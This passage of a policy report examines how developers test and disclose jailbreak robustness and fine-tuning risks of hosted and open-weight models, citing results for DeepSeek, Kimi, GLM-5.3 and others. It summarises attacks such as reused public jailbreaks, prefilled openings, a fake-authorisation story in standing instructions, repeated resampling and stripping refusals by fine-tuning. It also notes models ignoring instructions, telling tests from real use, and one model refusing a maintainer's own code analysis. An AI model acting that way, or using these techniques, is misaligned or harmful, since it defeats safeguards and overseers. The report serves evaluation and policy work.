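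Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and ready-made role-play, rarely worked. Six of these disguises succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and in 0.04% of attempts on Fable 5. If a system card reported results only for such attacks, both models would look almost unbreakable.

### A public index

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, gives customers a single score for each model. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation.

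Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally without filters, which is how a motivated attacker would encounter each kind. But averaging the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones hides the worst case. If refusals had two-thirds of the weight, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7. A model with 95% on both would score 95, although it failed to refuse five times as many harmful requests. Someone choosing a model for a high-risk use would need the two rates separately, and the rate at which attacks succeed over repeated attempts.

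### Why worst-case figures are scarce

Developers have given reasons for limiting what they test or publish. Anthropic leaves out benchmark results for models targeted in attack competitions, because attacks tailored to those models make comparisons unfair. It also now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on, as a security measure for more capable models, so they cannot measure how the model behaves without the classifiers. OpenAI declined to rerun its gpt-oss tests with best-of-N because it expected little improvement.

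Anthropic has also said that it avoids drawing "undue attention to misuse vectors" and disclosing competitively sensitive information. It said this when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the part of the Fable 5.1 card about the model's own misbehaviour. Concern about helping attackers may also limit what Anthropic publishes about harmful requests, but this is an inference. That concern would be a good reason to withhold attack texts but a weaker one to withhold success rates, from which an attacker could learn that repeated attempts work but not what to write.

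Only Franco cites cost as a reason for limiting testing, having abandoned one kind of attack on Fable 5.1 because of it. For developers, this reason can only be inferred, and it is an unconvincing one for limiting plain resampling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a public price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, generating 1,000 answers of 500 tokens to each of 300 requests would cost $6,000, or $60,000 if reasoning made the answers ten times as long. Judging the answers would cost extra, and skilled human attackers would cost far more.

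Reputation is another likely reason, though also an inferred one. The Decoder's headline reported that Opus 4.5 resisted injections better than its rivals but fell to strong attacks "alarmingly often". A company that publishes its rate for 100 attempts invites that kind of headline, which a competitor avoids by publishing only single-attempt results.

The difficulty of judging answers may also help explain why multi-attempt figures are more common for prompt injection. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but deciding whether an answer about drugs is harmful takes judgement. A judge's false alarms accumulate over many answers, so developers would need a control set or human checks to publish multi-attempt figures for harmful answers responsibly. Both take more work than running the model again.

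## What is tested before and after weights are released

Developers of open-weight models mostly report how the published version behaves, although anyone who downloads the weights can change them. Che and colleagues noted that the tests Meta reported for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' narrower tests of Inkling are exceptions.

Casper and colleagues note that many model cards, the documents that accompany released weights, also leave out how much training data the developer filtered and how much computing the filtering took. This makes it hard to work out why filtering reduced dangerous biology knowledge in some models but apparently not in gpt-oss.

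A refusal rate for the published version is somewhat useful to a company that plans to run the model unaltered. But if testers only made direct requests, the rate can be badly wrong even for that version.

### A jailbreak inherited from an earlier model

In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but three attacks that required no expertise in machine learning succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

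Two of the attacks were the public jailbreak and the prefilled opening described earlier. The third was a made-up story about a user with special authorisation, placed partly in the model's standing instructions. It took about 45 minutes to develop and worked 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it showed little of the jailbreak tax, the loss of ability that Nikolić and colleagues measured in jailbroken models.

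The public jailbreak dated from the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked unchanged on V4-Pro, so DeepSeek could easily have found the weakness before release. Software companies routinely check new versions for old bugs, and a developer can do the same with known jailbreaks. Passing such a check would prove little, since a developer can train a model to refuse one known text while variations still work. But the check takes little effort, and a failure warns the developer of a weakness, though for an open-weight model that warning is only fully useful before release.

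### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of cyberattacks, so that safety would not depend on refusals alone. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the amount of later training increased. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data (used between pre-training and the final stages) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

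Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Moonshot also tested a build trained without the removal. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

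| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 points over K3, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the gain. But it also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, so on this test the release gave attackers little that they could not already download.

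The result also depends on the number of attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, solving 81.0% of tasks within three attempts would mean a 43% chance of success per attempt. The released model would then solve 94% within five attempts, more than the unfiltered build solved within three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gain from extra attempts would be smaller. Scores for one attempt and for twenty would help show whether the removal left the model unable to produce some exploits or only made it need more attempts.

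Maier does not mention any test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability. There are reasons to expect that it could. O'Brien and colleagues got lasting protection by filtering data before training their models from scratch, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it probably still has whatever K3 had learned about security. Casper and colleagues also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking at all, because the skill is so closely tied to defensive work. However, OpenAI gained little by training gpt-oss on 264 security exercises, so an attacker with modest resources might not gain much either.

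Moonshot is unusually well placed to find out because it has the filtered model, the unfiltered model and the removed data. It could train the released model on increasing amounts of that data, starting small, and record how much it takes to reach 90.5%. The removal would be a minor obstacle if a few hundred examples were enough, but if it took most of the original data, the removal would protect against anyone who could not assemble a similar dataset.

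The released model is already very capable without any such training. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). Neither completed the institute's hardest range. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, so the result is consistent with Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro trails proprietary models that have been public for at least three months.

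### Four levels of attacker

The most detailed proposal for testing open-weight models is a framework published in November 2026 by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI, which itself releases such models. It covers only models near the frontier. The table lists the resources of attackers at each of the framework's four levels, with comparable cases from the tests discussed so far.

| Attacker | Means | Comparable case |
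|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software and published jailbreaks, with no changes to the weights | The reused jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Skilled developers | One machine and public tools for light fine-tuning or editing | Removing refusals with 51 examples |
| Professional teams | Full fine-tuning, model editing and the engineering of agents | OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss |
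| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's | Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3 |

Tse and colleagues recommend assessing a model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do by fine-tuning it, instead of by how the released version behaves. They call capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also recommend testing other changes to the weights, such as merging two models or compressing one, and giving auditors full access to the model's weights and internal activity.

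Two recent releases suggest how demanding this standard is. Moonshot raised K3's score on its exploit test from 33.3% to 90.5% by training it further, and K3's weights are public. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3, which has the same base as its open-weight predecessor, GLM-5.2. Post-training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, from 24.4 to 54.4, according to the model card cited in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). An attacker with the same data and computing power could presumably have achieved similar gains. If so, the worst case for K3's weights on Moonshot's test was at least 90.5%, almost three times the released version's score.

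A developer could fairly object that someone with a developer's resources does not need the release, because they could train their own model. OpenAI avoided this problem by assuming the attacker could not have trained gpt-oss from scratch. The fourth level is therefore right for estimating absolute risk but less useful for estimating marginal risk, for which the professional team is probably the better level.

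The framework also recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, which could count the same risk twice. A lower threshold makes sense for a score from the released version because it leaves room for what fine-tuning might add. A score from a fine-tuned model already includes that addition, so testers should then lower the threshold only to allow for the lack of filters and monitoring.

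The paper sets no thresholds specific to open weights and does not quantify the four levels, for example as a sum of money or an amount of computing. It recommends a combined judgement about where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can cope. Two developers could follow this advice and reach different decisions about the same model. The paper also describes simulated tampering as giving "tighter upper bounds" on what an attacker could extract, although such tests give only lower bounds.

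Developers are also advised to test again after any important change to the training data, the post-training, the model's tools or the way they release it. They should report estimates of the remaining risk with wider uncertainty than for a hosted model, because nobody knows how long the safety training will survive. The effort should depend on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model well below them needs only simplified tests, while one that exceeds them needs outside audits and the most intensive evaluation.

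### Three zones and the release of GLM-5.3

The test results and the other considerations place a model in one of three zones. The developer can release the full weights of a green-zone model, but only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. For a yellow-zone model, the developer restricts or staggers access, for instance by giving vetted researchers access or offering an API while it evaluates the weights. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model, which has crossed a threshold that the framework treats as unacceptable, such as one for biological threats.

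Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners tried it first, Z.AI then widened access, and it published the weights on 28 August. A Concordia AI researcher said this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason to delay releasing weights, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

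Staging gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still act on them. It does not reduce the risk of the final step, because once the weights are public, the model is as easy to modify as one released without delay. Under the framework, full release is for models in the green zone. The authors do not state which zone GLM-5.3 was in or give any results from fine-tuning it maliciously.

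Z.AI has published much more about GLM-5.3's capabilities than about its safeguards. In the model card, it says the model's cyber ability grew faster than it expected. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, Z.AI reports a score of 84.5 for GLM-5.3, slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it was behind both at exploiting flaws. On safeguards, IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Z.AI's statement that it spent the two-week delay on a comprehensive safety evaluation. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

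Z.AI described three protections in August: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and compared Claude with all its protections to a model that anyone can run without filters. Their comparison fairly reflects what attackers face but is a poor measure of how well each company trains its models to refuse.

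Z.AI published the framework more than two months after it released the weights, so its next release will be a better test of whether it follows its own recommendation. To do so, it would have to publish the scores of a maliciously fine-tuned version, the resources used to make that version and the threshold the company applied.

### Outside tests and their timing

Independent testers usually evaluate an open-weight model after its release. In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.AI released the model. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help with using agents to develop cyber exploits. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released,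 and Anthropic published its own on 29 September.

A month later, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported on tests by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Like ASR@N, "at least once" depends on the number of attempts, so readers need that number to interpret the result. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

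The pattern was similar for Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available. Four days later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine published the prefilling test that got past nearly all the model's refusals. AISI's results came out on 8 December. Both sets of findings came too late to affect the decision to release the weights, although they may influence the next release decision.

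The earlier Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Moonshot first offered it as a hosted model, and the US and UK institutes tested it before the weights were public. TechInformed reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot released the weights anyway. The test gave defenders some warning, but the hosting arrangement allowed only a selection of the usual evaluations. Testers with early access to the weights could have run all of them and also fine-tuned the model.

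Early access would be most valuable for tests that try to raise a model's dangerous skills. A serious attempt takes specialist data and a lot of computing power, whereas a company can repeat a prompt attack in an afternoon.

### Duties and advice

Few rules require developers to do any of this. The clearest are in the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. An open licence does not exempt a model from them. Tse and colleagues write that developers must evaluate these models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These requirements come from the Act itself, although Tse and colleagues attribute them to its Code of Practice, which is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply.

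The Code is more specific than the Act about elicitation. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should match the elicitation that relevant misusers could manage, with fine-tuning listed as one technique. Misusers of an open-weight model can modify the weights however they like, so a signatory who tested the model only with prompts would struggle to meet that standard. A developer who has not signed must still satisfy the Act, but has more freedom in how to do it.

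European rules also treat anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. This matters for a company that retrains an open-weight model and sells the result, but it is unlikely to stop an anonymous person from uploading a version without refusals. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often disappear from the altered copies on hosting platforms.

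Most other official texts are advice or evidence. CAISI's assessments describe what a model can do and impose no duty on its developer. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of risks and specify prohibited uses. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* reviews the science. Tse and colleagues cite it for the findings that tamper-resistant training is promising but hard to make robust, and that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The report does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model to do harm. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, including its "necessary step", is also advice.

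Developers can also impose duties through their licences. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review by Z.AI before they offer the model commercially as a service. Everyone else may run, fine-tune and sell the model without a review. The clause could affect how a few large cloud companies host GLM-5.3, but it does not affect the attackers that worst-case tests simulate.

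### The case for releasing anyway

Open-weight developers have serious arguments for accepting some of this risk. Open weights make safety research possible. Most of the experiments on importance sampling, guided search and fine-tuning in earlier sections used models that anyone can download, and outsiders could not have done them on a hosted model. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let people keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt models to neglected languages and depend less on a few large companies.

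Open weights also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let teams audit old code that rarely gets a security review. Cornelißen gives the example of an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own code. If the model had run on the maintainer's computer, no provider could have blocked the request. Casper and colleagues' doubts about separating attack from defence also support this argument, because a developer who removed all of a model's offensive skill might remove much of its defensive value too.

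Another argument is that the added risk is small. Moonshot says open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of cyber ability. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. That gap gives defenders time to use the stronger closed models first. But AISI also warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and staying a few months behind sets no absolute limit on what open models can do, because the closed frontier keeps advancing.

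Some commentators think the alarm goes beyond the evidence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes a warning by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". It contrasts this with the US and UK test of Kimi K3 in July, in which the model never ran arbitrary code in 41 tasks, while the best proprietary models did so in 20 on average. That result was reassuring about K3 but soon stopped being a good guide to open models. The tasks involved one hard target, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and GLM-5.3 arrived the next month with more than double its predecessor's score on the wider benchmark. By December, K3.1 Pro was level with Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges.

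Cornelißen argues that the release of GLM-5.3 lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone with the hardware to run it could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. The most compressed version needs 217 gigabytes of memory, and the uncompressed one needs about 1,500. But the hosted model might refuse or suspend the account, as Cornelißen acknowledges. A version of middling quality also just fits on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000, which is not much for an organised criminal group.

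These arguments are about whether the benefits of a release outweigh its risks, and a developer needs to measure the tampered model to use them properly. If the marginal risk is small, comparing the new model with existing ones after the same fine-tuning should confirm it. If hardware requirements keep out most attackers, the developer can say which of the four levels it is worried about and test at that level. A small laboratory with a model far below the frontier can reasonably cite cost, and the framework requires little of it. But cost is a weak excuse for a company that has just trained a model with nearly three trillion parameters, at least for skipping the cheaper half of the work, which is removing the refusals.
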